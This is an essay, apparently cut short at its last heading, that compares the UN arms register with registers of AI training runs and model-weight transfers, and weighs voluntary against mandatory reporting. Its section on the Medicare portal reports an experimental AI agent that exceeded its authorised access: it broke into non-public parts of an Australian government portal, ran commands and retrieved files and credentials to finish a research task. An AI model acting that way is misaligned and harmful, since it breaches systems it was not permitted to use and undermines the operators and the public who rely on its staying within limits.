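# The UN Register of Conventional Arms as a precedent for reporting AI training runs and model exports

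## What the UN arms register records, and what an AI register would record

The United Nations Register of Conventional Arms, or UNROCA, is a public record of the international trade in major weapons. Since 1992 the UN has asked every member state to report each year the tanks, aircraft, warships and other heavy arms it imported or exported in the previous calendar year. Reporting is voluntary, and nobody verifies the reports.

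The UN Register of Conventional Arms treats weapons transferred between countries quite differently from weapons that a country builds for itself. Much depends on this difference when judging whether the Register is a good model for reporting large AI training runs and international transfers of frontier models (the most capable of their time), and what its gaps imply for the choice between voluntary and mandatory reporting.

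### The request and the invitation

Resolution 46/36 L, the UN General Assembly's *Transparency in Armaments* (1991), founded the register after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. It passed on 9 December 1991 by 150 votes to none, with two abstentions, according to the catalogue entry for the UN General Assembly's *General and complete disarmament* (1991).

The resolution covers seven categories: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles with their launchers. Most have a physical threshold. For example, a tank must weigh at least 16.5 metric tons unladen and carry a main gun of at least 75 millimetres, and a missile must have a range of at least 25 kilometres.

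Some of these thresholds have come down. The standard minimum for a warship was 850 metric tons in 1991 and 750 by 2001 (United Nations, 2001), and it is now 500. The artillery threshold has dropped from 100 millimetres to 75. The aircraft and helicopter categories now also include armed drones, and the missile category now includes shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles.

The register's seven categories exclude small arms and light weapons, which range from pistols to light mortars. The UN has invited states to report these weapons since 2003. The expert group whose report the United Nations (2016) published went further, recommending that states report them in parallel with the seven categories, on a trial basis and on a separate form. This led to the "seven plus one" formula in use today. Holtom, Mensah and Nicolin (2022), researchers at the UN's disarmament research institute, point out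 in *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers* that the "plus one" is still a lesser commitment because the formula addresses only states "in a position to do so".

A larger distinction is that the 1991 resolution treats data on trade differently from data on holdings and domestic purchases. States are "requested" to provide data on imports and exports, but the resolution only "invites" them to add "available background information" on their military holdings and on purchases from national production. According to the United Nations booklet, states may send this background information in any form they like and may ask the UN not to publish the figures. The invitation was meant to be provisional, "pending the expansion of the Register", but it is still in place more than three decades later. A resolution of December 2025 again seeks such data "voluntarily", according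 to the yearly letter to governments from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, which runs the Register (UNODA 2026).

### One delivery, reported from both ends

Each row of the reporting form gives a category, a partner country, the number of items, the state of origin if that is not the exporter, and any intermediate location. Two optional columns for remarks follow.

In 2023 the United States delivered four F-35A fighters to Denmark. The United States recorded the transfer in its Register return, which it also circulated at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) as *Report of international conventional arms transfers* (US Mission to the OSCE, 2025). Denmark recorded it in *Information Exchange on Conventional Arms Transfers* (Permanent Mission of Denmark in Vienna, 2024), which it filed for the OSCE's own exchange. That exchange uses the Register's categories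 and columns.

| Field | United States, exports | Denmark, imports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calendar year | 2023 | 2023 |
| Category | IV (a), combat aircraft | IV, combat aircraft |
| Partner | Denmark | USA |
| Number of items | 4 | 4 |
| State of origin, if not the exporter | None | (blank) |
| Intermediate location | (blank) | (blank) |
| Description | F-35A | F-35 |
| Comments | (blank) | (blank) |

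The register's form has no column for the price, delivery date or purpose of a transfer. The sender and receiver each report the same transfer, so anyone can compare the two entries.

Exporters' and importers' reports do not always agree. For the same year, the United States reported exporting five F-35As to the Netherlands. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of the Netherlands' *Report of international conventional arms transfers* lists two, imported from Italy, with the United States as state of origin. Italy has an assembly line for the aircraft, which probably explains why it is listed as the exporter. The numbers may differ because the Register lets each state choose its criterion for when a transfer has taken place. The United States gives transfer of title and control as its criterion, and the Netherlands gives the equipment's departure from the exporter's territory.

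States should report only transfers that took effect during the year, but practice varies. Denmark's export sheet for 2023 marks 24 combat aircraft for Argentina as an "authorized permanent export", which suggests they were licensed but not necessarily delivered. The British return for 2024, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Report of international conventional arms transfers*, openly mixes actual and authorised transfers. Item counts are also a poor guide to a transfer's importance. In the British return, one row covers five Challenger 2 tanks for Ukraine, and another covers a single Cromwell, a Second World War tank that went to Australia for public display.

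Because remarks are optional, a row can contain even less detail. Holtom and colleagues report that China and Russia give only numbers. Russia's report for 2021 listed 12 combat aircraft exported to Vietnam without naming the type, whereas Belarus identified the four it sent to Serbia as MiG-29s.

The experts who drew up the register's procedures in 1992 did not try to define a transfer fully, and according to the United Nations booklet, states had not agreed on a common definition since. The experts' guideline, which applies to every entry, is that an international transfer involves the passing of title to and control over the equipment, as well as its physical movement. So a state that ships tanks to its own troops abroad has not made a transfer. But a state that has stored tanks on an ally's territory does make a transfer when it hands them over to that ally, even though the tanks cross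 no border at that point.

### Nil returns, publication and review

A country with nothing to declare is still supposed to file a nil return, which states that it had no imports or exports in the seven categories that year. Without one, a blank in the database could mean either that the country had no transfers or that it didn't report. States that expect to have no imports or exports can now file a rolling nil return, which holds for three years. Nil returns take little effort, but the system relies on countries with nothing to declare continuing to file them. Nil returns fell from 59 percent of submissions in 2000–2003 to 10 percent for 2020, by the count that Holtom and colleagues cite.

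Returns are due by 31 May for the previous calendar year. The deadline was originally 30 April, but the 1997 expert group recommended an extra month to help states prepare accurate reports. For decades the Secretary-General published the returns in a yearly report, and the 2025 edition ran to 157 pages (United Nations, 2025). The returns also appear in an online database, where UNODA said in February 2026 that it would publish that year's submissions. Seventy-five states reported in 2025.

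About every three years, the Secretary-General appoints a group of government experts to review the Register and recommend changes to the General Assembly. Most of the adjustments described above came about this way. The process is slow. Expert groups had discussed the status of small arms since 2000 before arriving at the 2016 trial. According to Holtom and colleagues, every group has also discussed treating national production like imports and exports, so far without result.

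Neither the 1991 resolution nor its annex provides for inspections or penalties, and the UN compiles whatever states submit. Poland's return for 2024 was its first to omit imports of major weapons. Defence24's *Poland Made Its Arms Imports Classified* looked for the missing deliveries in other countries' returns and found, among other things, that South Korea had reported exporting 56 K2 tanks to Poland. The reconstruction was incomplete because several large exporters had not yet filed for that year.

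### Training compute and weights

In an AI register, trained models would take the place of weapons. A language model starts as a long list of numbers, called parameters, with more or less random values. During a training run, computers feed the model text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and repeatedly adjust the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. The finished numbers are the model's weights. Anyone who has them can run the model or alter it by training it further.

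Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that the run uses. Many laws use it as a threshold, much as the Register uses tonnage and calibre. A common rule of thumb gives an estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

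Meta published both inputs for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, a little over a quarter of the estimate for Llama.

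The rule gives only a rough estimate, and training compute is harder to measure than a ship's displacement. For models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only those parameters. It also leaves out failed runs and the computing a model uses to generate practice answers in later stages of training, which can be considerable. Two developers could report quite different figures for similar projects, depending on what they include.

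Model weights are also much easier to move than a ship. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on a single portable drive.

### Four ways for a model to reach another country

From here on, a "model transfer" means giving a party in another country a model's weights, not just letting that party use the model over the internet. The Register's rules contain nothing about AI models, and no published author appears to have applied its title-and-control guideline to weights, so the comparisons in this table are inferences.

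| Route | Who controls the weights afterwards | Nearest case under the Register | Model transfer? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer copies weights to a data centre abroad | The developer, if it keeps everyone else out | Supply to a state's own forces abroad, which is not a transfer | No |
| The developer licenses the weights to a foreign party and hands over a copy | Both | An ordinary export | Yes |
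| Open-weight release: the developer publishes the weights for download | Anyone who downloads them | None | Yes, without a named recipient |
| Foreign customers use the model over the internet | The developer | None | No |

Data centres abroad are the hardest case to classify. A developer that runs its own locked-down servers in another country is roughly like an army that supplies its own overseas base. But if the host company or government gains the ability to copy or run the weights, a transfer has happened, just as it does when an owner hands stored tanks to the country where they are kept. Many arrangements will fall in between, such as when a developer rents machines from a foreign cloud provider, and an outsider may not be able to tell whether they count as transfers.

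A company that licenses an AI model gets a working copy of the weights, while the developer keeps the legal rights and its own copy. By contrast, Denmark received both title to its four F-35s and control over them, and the United States no longer had the aircraft. An AI register would therefore have to define a transfer almost entirely by control rather than title. The number column would also be meaningless, since the recipient of one copy can make a thousand.

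Open-weight release meets the definition of an export because it gives the weights to people in other countries, but it fits the form badly. There is no single country to enter in the partner column, and receiving governments may not know who has downloaded the weights. The sensible entry would be a single row for the publication, with no matching import.

A register of transfers would not cover access over the internet, because the customer receives only answers to questions and the developer can cut off the service at any time. Most people abroad use the leading closed models this way, so the register would omit most of those models' international use.

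### Training runs and transfers need separate entries

An AI register might record training runs, model transfers or both. Model transfers most closely resemble arms transfers, on which the Register requests data, while training runs most closely resemble national production, on which it only invites data. This parallel is again an inference, but if it holds, the Register is a stronger precedent for reporting transfers than for reporting training runs. States have reported arms transfers for three decades, and the exporter and importer can both report the same transfer. Hardly any states report national production, and only four gave figures for it in their 2022 submissions, according to Holtom and colleagues.

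States also don't all count the same thing. For 2023, the United States reported procurement of 64 combat aircraft and 8 warships but didn't explain what stage those purchases had reached. For 2024, the British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office reported 623 Boxer armoured vehicles and explained that this was the total procurement figure, for vehicles on contract. A training-run register would raise the same question of when to report: at the start of a run, at the end, or when the developer releases the model.

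In November 1991, amendments in the UN General Assembly's *General and complete disarmament* (1991) file proposed a voluntary register that would "include production and stockpiles" as well as transfers. The Assembly only invited countries to report production. Holtom and colleagues call the outcome discriminatory because countries that buy their weapons abroad have to be more open than countries that make their own.

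If an AI register kept the same division and requested reports only on transfers, a country could train the most capable model in the world, keep the weights on servers at home, sell access to customers everywhere, and still file a nil return every year.

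## The case for a voluntary register

Supporters of a voluntary register accept that it leaves gaps like this one. They argue that governments will not agree to anything stronger, at least at first, and that a register can still cover most of the activity it tracks if the few biggest participants report.

### Why a request could pass in 1991

Governments had resisted an arms register for decades. In 1965 Malta asked the General Assembly to have a disarmament committee consider arms transfers, and lost by 19 votes to 18, with 39 abstentions. In 1968 Denmark proposed that the Secretary-General ask governments whether they would contribute data to a register, but the draft never came to a vote. *Arms Watch* (Laurance, Wezeman and Wulf, 1993), a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) study of the Register's first year, recounts this history. As late as 1990, the Italian ambassador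 who chaired a UN study of the arms trade thought a general register might be too difficult as a first step.

Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 increased political support for an arms register. Iraq had built up a large arsenal during the 1980s, much of it imported, and reporters were publishing lists of the foreign firms that had supplied it. IDSA's *The Inadequacies of the UN Arms Register*, an Indian critique, traces the Register to a belief in the US-led camp that "something must be done" to prevent another such build-up. Britain's prime minister proposed a register to other European leaders in April 1991, and the European Community and Japan took the idea to the UN. Hansard's *Arms Transfers* records that Douglas Hurd, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament a register would make excessive build-ups easier to monitor.

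In July 1991 the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which had been the leading arms exporters for most of the 1980s, also began talks on a stronger measure, restraining destabilising sales. According to Laurance and colleagues, the five couldn't agree on how to identify a destabilising sale before delivery, or on whether controls should apply to orders or deliveries. Orders from their own armed forces were also falling as the Cold War ended, so arms companies pressed them not to restrict exports. The Register avoided this dispute because states report deliveries after the fact and nobody has to approve them.

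Laurance thought buyers and sellers both accepted the Register because they feared something worse. Buyers suspected a northern conspiracy to deny them weapons, and sellers faced protests from their arms industries over possible export controls. Ian Anthony, who led SIPRI's arms trade project, defended a weak register in the preface to *Arms Watch*. Anthony wrote that critics should recognise that the choice was "between a voluntary, limited register and no register at all".

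The history supports this claim only in part. The permanent members failed to agree on restricting sales, which is a much bigger demand than reporting them. A binding duty to report doesn't seem to have come to a vote in 1991, so the idea that it would have failed is a guess, though a reasonable one. Even the rival amendments that would have extended the register to production called it "voluntary". A legal duty would also have needed a treaty, since the General Assembly can only make recommendations to states on such matters. Governments adopted a treaty with a duty to report, the Arms Trade Treaty, only in 2013.

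Some supporters also think that information is worth more when governments agree to share it. In the foreword to *Arms Watch*, SIPRI's director, Adam Daniel Rotfeld, argued that neither figures a government releases on its own nor data collected by force, as in Iraq, could promote dialogue between states. Rotfeld wrote that dialogue needed an agreed body of official data, and that governments would have to cooperate to get a realistic picture of who was acquiring weapons. UNODA likewise presents the Register mainly as a way to build trust, and also as a source of early warning. Laurance expected silence to be informative too, because a state that didn't report might seem to be admitting that its purchases were destabilising. This made sense when most states seemed likely to join, but it makes less sense when most don't report, because their neighbours can then learn very little from their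 silence.

The Register is voluntary internationally, but national law can make reporting compulsory. Hurd told Parliament that Britain would need new legal powers to disclose the information, and promised legislation requiring disclosure of all imports and exports in the seven categories. Holtom and colleagues say that many of the largest exporters still report because national laws or regulations require it. The record of the Register's best participants is therefore partly evidence for legal duties to report, though ones that each country imposes on itself.

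### A few exporters make most of the transfers

The Register does badly when its coverage is measured by the share of countries that report. It does much better when measured by the share of all transfers that appear in at least one report, because a small group of countries sells most of the world's major weapons.

SIPRI estimates that the five largest exporters accounted for 75 percent of arms transfers by volume in 2012–2021, and the top 20 for 98 percent. *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?* (2022), published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that all 20 have published information on their exports through the Register or the Arms Trade Treaty, while only a handful of them did so 30 years earlier. Holtom and colleagues found that half of the 20 largest exporters of 1992–2021 had reported to the Register for at least 27 of its first 30 years.

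Seventy-eight governments reported for 1992, the register's first year, fewer than half of those the UN had asked. According to Laurance and colleagues, they still accounted for 98 percent of the value of that year's exports of major weapons and about 65 percent of imports.

A quarter of a century later, far fewer countries were reporting, but most of the big exporters still were. Wezeman (2019), in *Reporting to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms for 2017*, counted returns from 48 of the 193 UN members. The 48 included all of the ten largest exporters of 2013–17 except Israel.

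| Returns for 2017 | Exporters | Importers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten largest of 2013–17 that reported | 9 | 3 |
| Their share of world trade by volume, 2013–17 | 86% | 20% |
| Entries in all returns | 306 | 83 |
| Entries whose partner country did not report | 153 | 11 |

UNODA estimates that the Register captures around 90 percent of the global arms trade by volume because the largest exporters report fairly consistently. Wezeman, who criticizes other aspects of the Register, thinks the 2017 figures support an estimate of this size.

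The estimate is probably too high, because it depends on which countries file returns, and a country can file one and still omit transfers. Wezeman found that Russia's return for 2017 left out up to 15 fighters and up to 15 attack helicopters delivered to Egypt, although Russian media and the president's office had reported them. UNIDIR describes another, growing gap. More buyers now assemble weapons at home under licence, and governments don't report these as transfers. The estimate also assumes that the largest exporters will keep reporting, which is less certain since the United States, the largest exporter, withdrew from the Register in 2026.

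### What exporters' returns reveal

An exporter's return names its customers, so it also discloses part of their trade. For 2017, 29 exporters named 86 countries as recipients, only 33 of which filed a return themselves. The 153 export entries in the table each record a delivery to a country that gave the UN no information about its imports that year.

Exporters' reports have filled gaps in importers' reports since the Register's first year. Saudi Arabia did not report for 1992, so Laurance and colleagues compiled an import return for it from its suppliers' declarations. Exporters' reports can also supply a detail that an importer withholds. Australia's return for 2017 listed missile imports from the United States but gave the number as "Not declared". The American return gave it as four.

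Some entries disclose transfers that outsiders did not know about. The first year's returns revealed that China had sent artillery to Iran and that Italy had sent artillery to Nigeria. Wezeman writes that a substantial part of what China and Russia have reported over the years was new or more detailed than other sources. France's return for 2017 listed more than 600 armoured vehicles for nine countries, in numbers that nobody had yet published. But Wezeman also says that most of the Register's data is available elsewhere and is valuable mainly because governments have officially confirmed it.

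The best-known example of a useful return is Ukraine's 2007 return, which declared deliveries of tanks, artillery and small arms to Kenya. Shortly afterwards, in 2008, pirates seized a ship carrying new weapons from Ukraine to Kenya. Journalists and arms specialists working with the UN then determined that at least some of the weapons sent to Kenya had gone on to what is now South Sudan. Holtom and colleagues say that governments used Ukraine's return in confidential talks, and that its publication also allowed an open debate about Kenya's conduct.

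Pirates drew attention to the shipment, investigators traced the weapons, and the Register helped them uncover the diversion. Ukraine's return officially stated where the weapons were supposed to be, which investigators could compare with where they were. A register of model transfers might do something similar. If a developer had reported licensing its weights to a company in one country, and a copy later turned up in another, investigators would at least know where to start. This comparison is an inference, as is the larger one with AI that follows.

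### Would a few AI companies be enough?

The hardware for AI is at least as concentrated as the arms trade. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the United States and China control roughly 90 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and a few American companies dominate the industry. If a small number of developers carry out most frontier training runs, a voluntary register that all of them joined would cover most of the training compute, even if most countries had no participants.

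At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, adopted a non-binding declaration on AI. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, rejected centralised global oversight there. Someone who agreed with Anthony in 1993 could fairly say that the choice is again between a voluntary agreement and none, at least among all the major powers. Individual governments can go further, and the European Union already has.

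The analogy is weaker for training runs. When a country doesn't report its arms imports to the Register, exporters' reports can still reveal them. A training run has no importer, so if the developer doesn't report it, there may be no other participant whose report would reveal it. A training-run register missing one of the ten largest developers would have no record of that developer's runs, whereas an arms register missing one of the ten largest exporters still shows much of what the rest of the world buys.

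### What the voluntary schemes ask, and who has joined

AI companies already make commitments or file reports under several voluntary schemes, whereas governments report to the Register.

The oldest of the three main voluntary schemes is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how they will measure the risks of their most capable models. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, they also said they would not develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. The UK government, which hosted the summit with South Korea, described the group as a world first because it included companies from China and the Middle East. Four more companies joined in February 2025, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai (MLex, 2025).

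The second scheme is closer to a register because companies file reports on a standard form. In 2023 the G7 group of rich democracies agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a reporting framework for the code in February 2025 and published a revised version in May 2026. Participants must report at least once a year and answer every question, and the OECD publishes their answers in full. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* says staff check whether the form is complete and the links work, but not whether the answers are true. A company may be removed from the list if it fails to report on time or if the OECD finds that it gave inaccurate information. The UN has no equivalent penalty for states.

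The newest scheme is the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments of February 2026. Participating companies agreed to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems, and to test the systems in more languages and cultural settings. Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* lists the Indian developers Sarvam and Soket among the participants, alongside the leading frontier companies. The OECD has since added questions on both commitments to its own form.

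| Scheme | Participants | By country of headquarters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | 20 companies | United States 11, China 3, South Korea 2, United Arab Emirates 2, Canada 1, France 1 |
| Hiroshima reports, 2025 | 25 reports | Japan 9, United States 7, Canada 2, Germany 2, five other countries 1 each |
| Hiroshima reports, 2026 (to 19 November) | 35 reports | France 10, Japan 8, United States 7, Canada 4, South Korea 2, four other countries 1 each |
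| New Delhi commitments (2026) | Leading frontier companies and Indian developers | India and other countries |

The Hiroshima counts come from the OECD's list of published reports. They include many organisations that don't train frontier models, such as the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school. This is partly deliberate, because the OECD designed the revised version to attract smaller organisations and companies that only use AI. The rise from 25 reports to 35 is therefore a poor measure of how much frontier training the scheme covers.

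The major American developers matter more for the concentration argument, and their record is mixed but fairly good. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all reported in 2025, and Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI reported again in 2026. At least 15 of the first 25 participants have filed twice. But Meta and xAI, which both signed the Seoul commitments, did not report in 2025.

No Chinese organisation appears in the Hiroshima list for either year. Only organisations in eligible jurisdictions may take part, so their absence doesn't prove that Chinese developers refused. Still, if the United States and China together hold 90 percent of the computing infrastructure, a scheme without China can't match the coverage that UNODA claims for the arms register unless China's share is very small. The Seoul commitments include three Chinese companies, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba.

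Organisations also promise reports more readily than they submit them. When the OECD launched the revised framework, it listed 55 organisations that had pledged to use it (OECD 2026). About 20 of them had a report on the site by 19 November. Mistral, a French developer, had pledged but had no report there. The OECD accepts reports at any time, so some of the other missing reports may just be late.

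None of these schemes is a register of training runs or model transfers. The Seoul companies promised to describe how they manage risk, not to list the models they train. OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, the 2025 questionnaire, asks about testing, security, data sources, governance and research. Its closest question is how a company limits access to unreleased model weights. It does not ask how many large models the company trained, how much compute it used, or which foreign organisations received the weights. The 2026 form, OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, doesn't ask for this information either in its sections on risk, security, transparency and governance. It asks whether the company stores its weights in a secure, access-controlled environment, which the company can answer by ticking a box.

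Defenders of the voluntary approach can reply that getting companies to report at all is the hard part, and that the OECD could add a few questions later. The New Delhi questions show that it can do this quickly. The arms register is a less encouraging precedent, since governments have discussed for three decades whether to treat national production the same way as trade and still haven't done so.

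### Do companies report only what flatters them?

A company that volunteers to describe its own practices has an incentive to make them sound good, and the first Hiroshima reports don't dispel this worry. OECD (2025) concluded from them that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure, but the evidence was the developers' own accounts. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, noted that the answers varied widely, partly because the form had so little structure. In Anthropic (2025), the company's own report, the first two answers refer the reader to pages on its website, which the company can change at any time.

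One reply is that reporting can be useful even when nobody checks it. The *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications says that participants described several internal benefits from reporting. This is plausible, but it comes from companies that chose to take part.

A better reply is that when companies answer the same questions, outsiders can compare their answers and see who has left something out. The OECD has moved in this direction by replacing many of its open questions with lists of options.

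The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, compares AI developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose and gives no credit for information they withhold. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. So a company can disclose a great deal without a general legal duty to do so, and researchers can publicly identify companies that disclose little.

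The index's results give less reason to think this pressure works. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The two averages aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers had changed some of the indicators and added companies, but they concluded that transparency had got worse. Companies disclosed least about a group of subjects that included training compute, which is the main thing a register of training runs would need to record.

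A partial remedy, modeled on the arms register, is to ask for facts that are hard to embellish. A government can describe its export policy favorably, but on the Register's form it mostly reports a number and a country. Companies could likewise use a voluntary AI form to report the training compute of each large run and the recipient of each set of weights. A company could still lie or leave an entry blank, but it would have much less room to describe its conduct favorably.

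## The case for a legal duty to report

Supporters of mandatory reporting say the main weakness of a voluntary register is that a company can decline to file if it finds even a short form too revealing. They argue that the actors whose work most needs watching have the most reason to stay silent, so a voluntary register mostly collects reports from the actors that worry people least. In their view, only a legal duty with a penalty for ignoring it can get the rest to report.

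### Do the most worrying actors stay silent?

The arms register gives this argument partial support. China and Russia have both disclosed sales that outsiders didn't know about, and Ukraine declared its tank exports to Kenya. Much of the non-reporting seems to come from countries with little or nothing to report, since nil returns, which declare no transfers, have fallen much faster than other returns.

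Concealment is easier to see in the returns themselves. Russia and Poland, for example, have filed returns that left out major deliveries. Governments that take part can therefore still choose which transfers to report, and counting participants won't reveal the omissions.

AI developers' record of reporting is also mixed. On the Foundation Model Transparency Index, xAI, a frontier developer, scored far below IBM, whose models are not among the most capable. But most of the major American developers filed Hiroshima reports in 2025. Nobody seems to have shown that developers that don't report take greater risks than those that do. That would be hard to show without the information that the non-reporting developers withhold.

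Some economists would expect silence to be rare even without a legal duty to report. Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods at no cost will do so, because buyers assume the worst about sellers who say nothing.

Suppose that ten developers have risk levels from 1 (safest) to 10 (most dangerous), and that outsiders assign every silent developer the average risk of the silent group. If nobody reports, the average is 5.5, so developers 1 to 5 can improve their reputations by reporting. The average of the remaining five is then 8, so developers 6 and 7 report too. Developer 8 follows, then developer 9. Only developer 10 is still silent, so outsiders can infer that it is the most dangerous.

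Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) showed that this reasoning fails if outsiders can't tell whether a silent party had anything to disclose. A shortage of staff has a similar effect. Suppose there are ten more developers, with an average risk of 5.5, that never report because they have nobody to do it. Developers 1 to 6 still report, but the average risk of the silent group is only about 6.4, so developers 7 to 10 look safer if they stay silent.

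The most common reply to the selection argument is that governments often fail to report because they lack staff, not because they are hiding something, and this is probably true of many small states. But if the example is a fair guide (applying it to registers is an inference), these innocent failures make a voluntary register worse at exposing states that are hiding something, because it is harder to tell the two groups apart.

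The choice of remedy should depend on why a government fails to report. A fine won't help a ministry that has nobody to fill in the form, but training or a simpler form might. Frontier AI developers can't easily claim that they lack the money to report, since the European Commission estimates that training a model at the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP costs tens of millions of euros.

### What a penalty can change

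A simple model shows when a fine should make a difference. A company that cares only about money will report if

benefit of reporting + (chance of getting caught × fine) > cost of disclosure

Reporting might earn a company a reputation for openness, but it also takes staff time, exposes secrets and draws unwelcome attention. A voluntary register imposes no fine for failing to report. If disclosure would leave a company €20 million worse off overall, a €1 million fine won't change its decision, even if it is certain to get caught. A €300 million fine will, as long as the company thinks its chance of getting caught is greater than one in 15.

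Real companies also worry about prosecution and scandal, and many obey laws without doing this calculation, so a duty probably achieves more than the formula implies. But a duty only binds those within reach of the law. No court fines a government for a missing UN return the way a national regulator can fine a company. Whether treaty duties make states report more is a separate question that needs its own evidence. National laws on companies also do little about a government's secret training runs.

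### The Medicare portal

A recent case in Australia shows how late a voluntary disclosure can come. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model for internal use, without the full safeguards of its public products. According to *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), one of the model's tasks was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. The model struggled to find the figures, then discovered a way into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, where it ran commands and retrieved internal files. OpenAI said the model did not access individual patients' records.

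Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament:

| Date (2026, Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
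| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |

OpenAI sent the email to an address for tip-offs from the public, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The company later apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before reporting the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) records that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light without the email. Despite the extra time, the email was not fully accurate. It said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but the public statement 18 days later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

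The case is good evidence for deadlines but weaker evidence for the selection argument, because OpenAI came forward and its explanation for the delay has more to do with caution than with concealment. A deadline works whatever a company's motives, because a company that must report within days can't wait for a complete picture. But a deadline that runs from discovery could have shortened only the last 29 of the 83 days. OpenAI took the other 54 to find the breach, in a review of billions of agent runs after a separate incident in July. The government also needed a better place to receive the report.

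A register of training runs would not have recorded the breach, which was an incident rather than a training run. Australia might have learned from an entry that the experimental model existed, but not what it did on an Australian server.

The Australian government has since said it will create an AI regulator with power to penalise companies that do not "rapidly" notify it of cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It also accepted 18 recommendations from an official review. The recommendation on reporting is only that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Legislation is due in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry that they would welcome mandatory incident reporting.

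### The American order of 2023

For about 15 months the United States had a reporting duty that came close to a register of training runs. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, powerful "dual-use foundation models". The department's proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) sets out what the order required them to report:

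- current and planned training, and how the company protects it from attack
- who owns and possesses the weights, and how the company secures them
- the results of safety tests in which people try to make the model misbehave

Owners of large computing clusters also had to report where these were and how much computing power they had.

The department began with a mandatory survey in January 2024. In September it proposed replacing this with quarterly reports, which would cover the past quarter and plans for the next six months. The proposal applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, as Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* explains. A company that no longer met the criteria would have had to file seven quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed before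 it could stop reporting. These reports resemble the arms register's nil returns, except that failing to file one would have been an offence.

Of these duties, the question about weights comes closest to a register of model transfers. A company that gave a copy to a foreign partner would presumably have had to report, but only to the US government, that someone else now possessed the weights.

The order also partly addressed the problem that a training run has no importer to report it. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*, it imposed record-keeping and reporting requirements concerning foreigners who use American cloud services, including to train large models. Under the order's text in the Federal Register (2023), foreign resellers of those services would have to record each customer's identity, source of payment and internet addresses. So if a foreign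 developer didn't report a run on rented American machines, the cloud company's report might still have revealed it. The principle is much the same as the Register's reporting by both exporter and importer, though no published author seems to have made the comparison.

The duty had a weak legal foundation. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center describes as a Cold War-era law giving presidents powers to ensure the nation's defence. Congress never passed a law specifically requiring the reports. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. The proposed rule never became final.

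Federal policy has since returned to voluntary disclosure. A June 2026 order encourages developers to give the government access to their most advanced models 30 days before release and forbids agencies from imposing licensing or preclearance, according to Defense One (2026). An earlier outline asked for 90 days, and the administration dropped a stricter version after companies complained of overregulation.

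### Duties in Europe, California and New York

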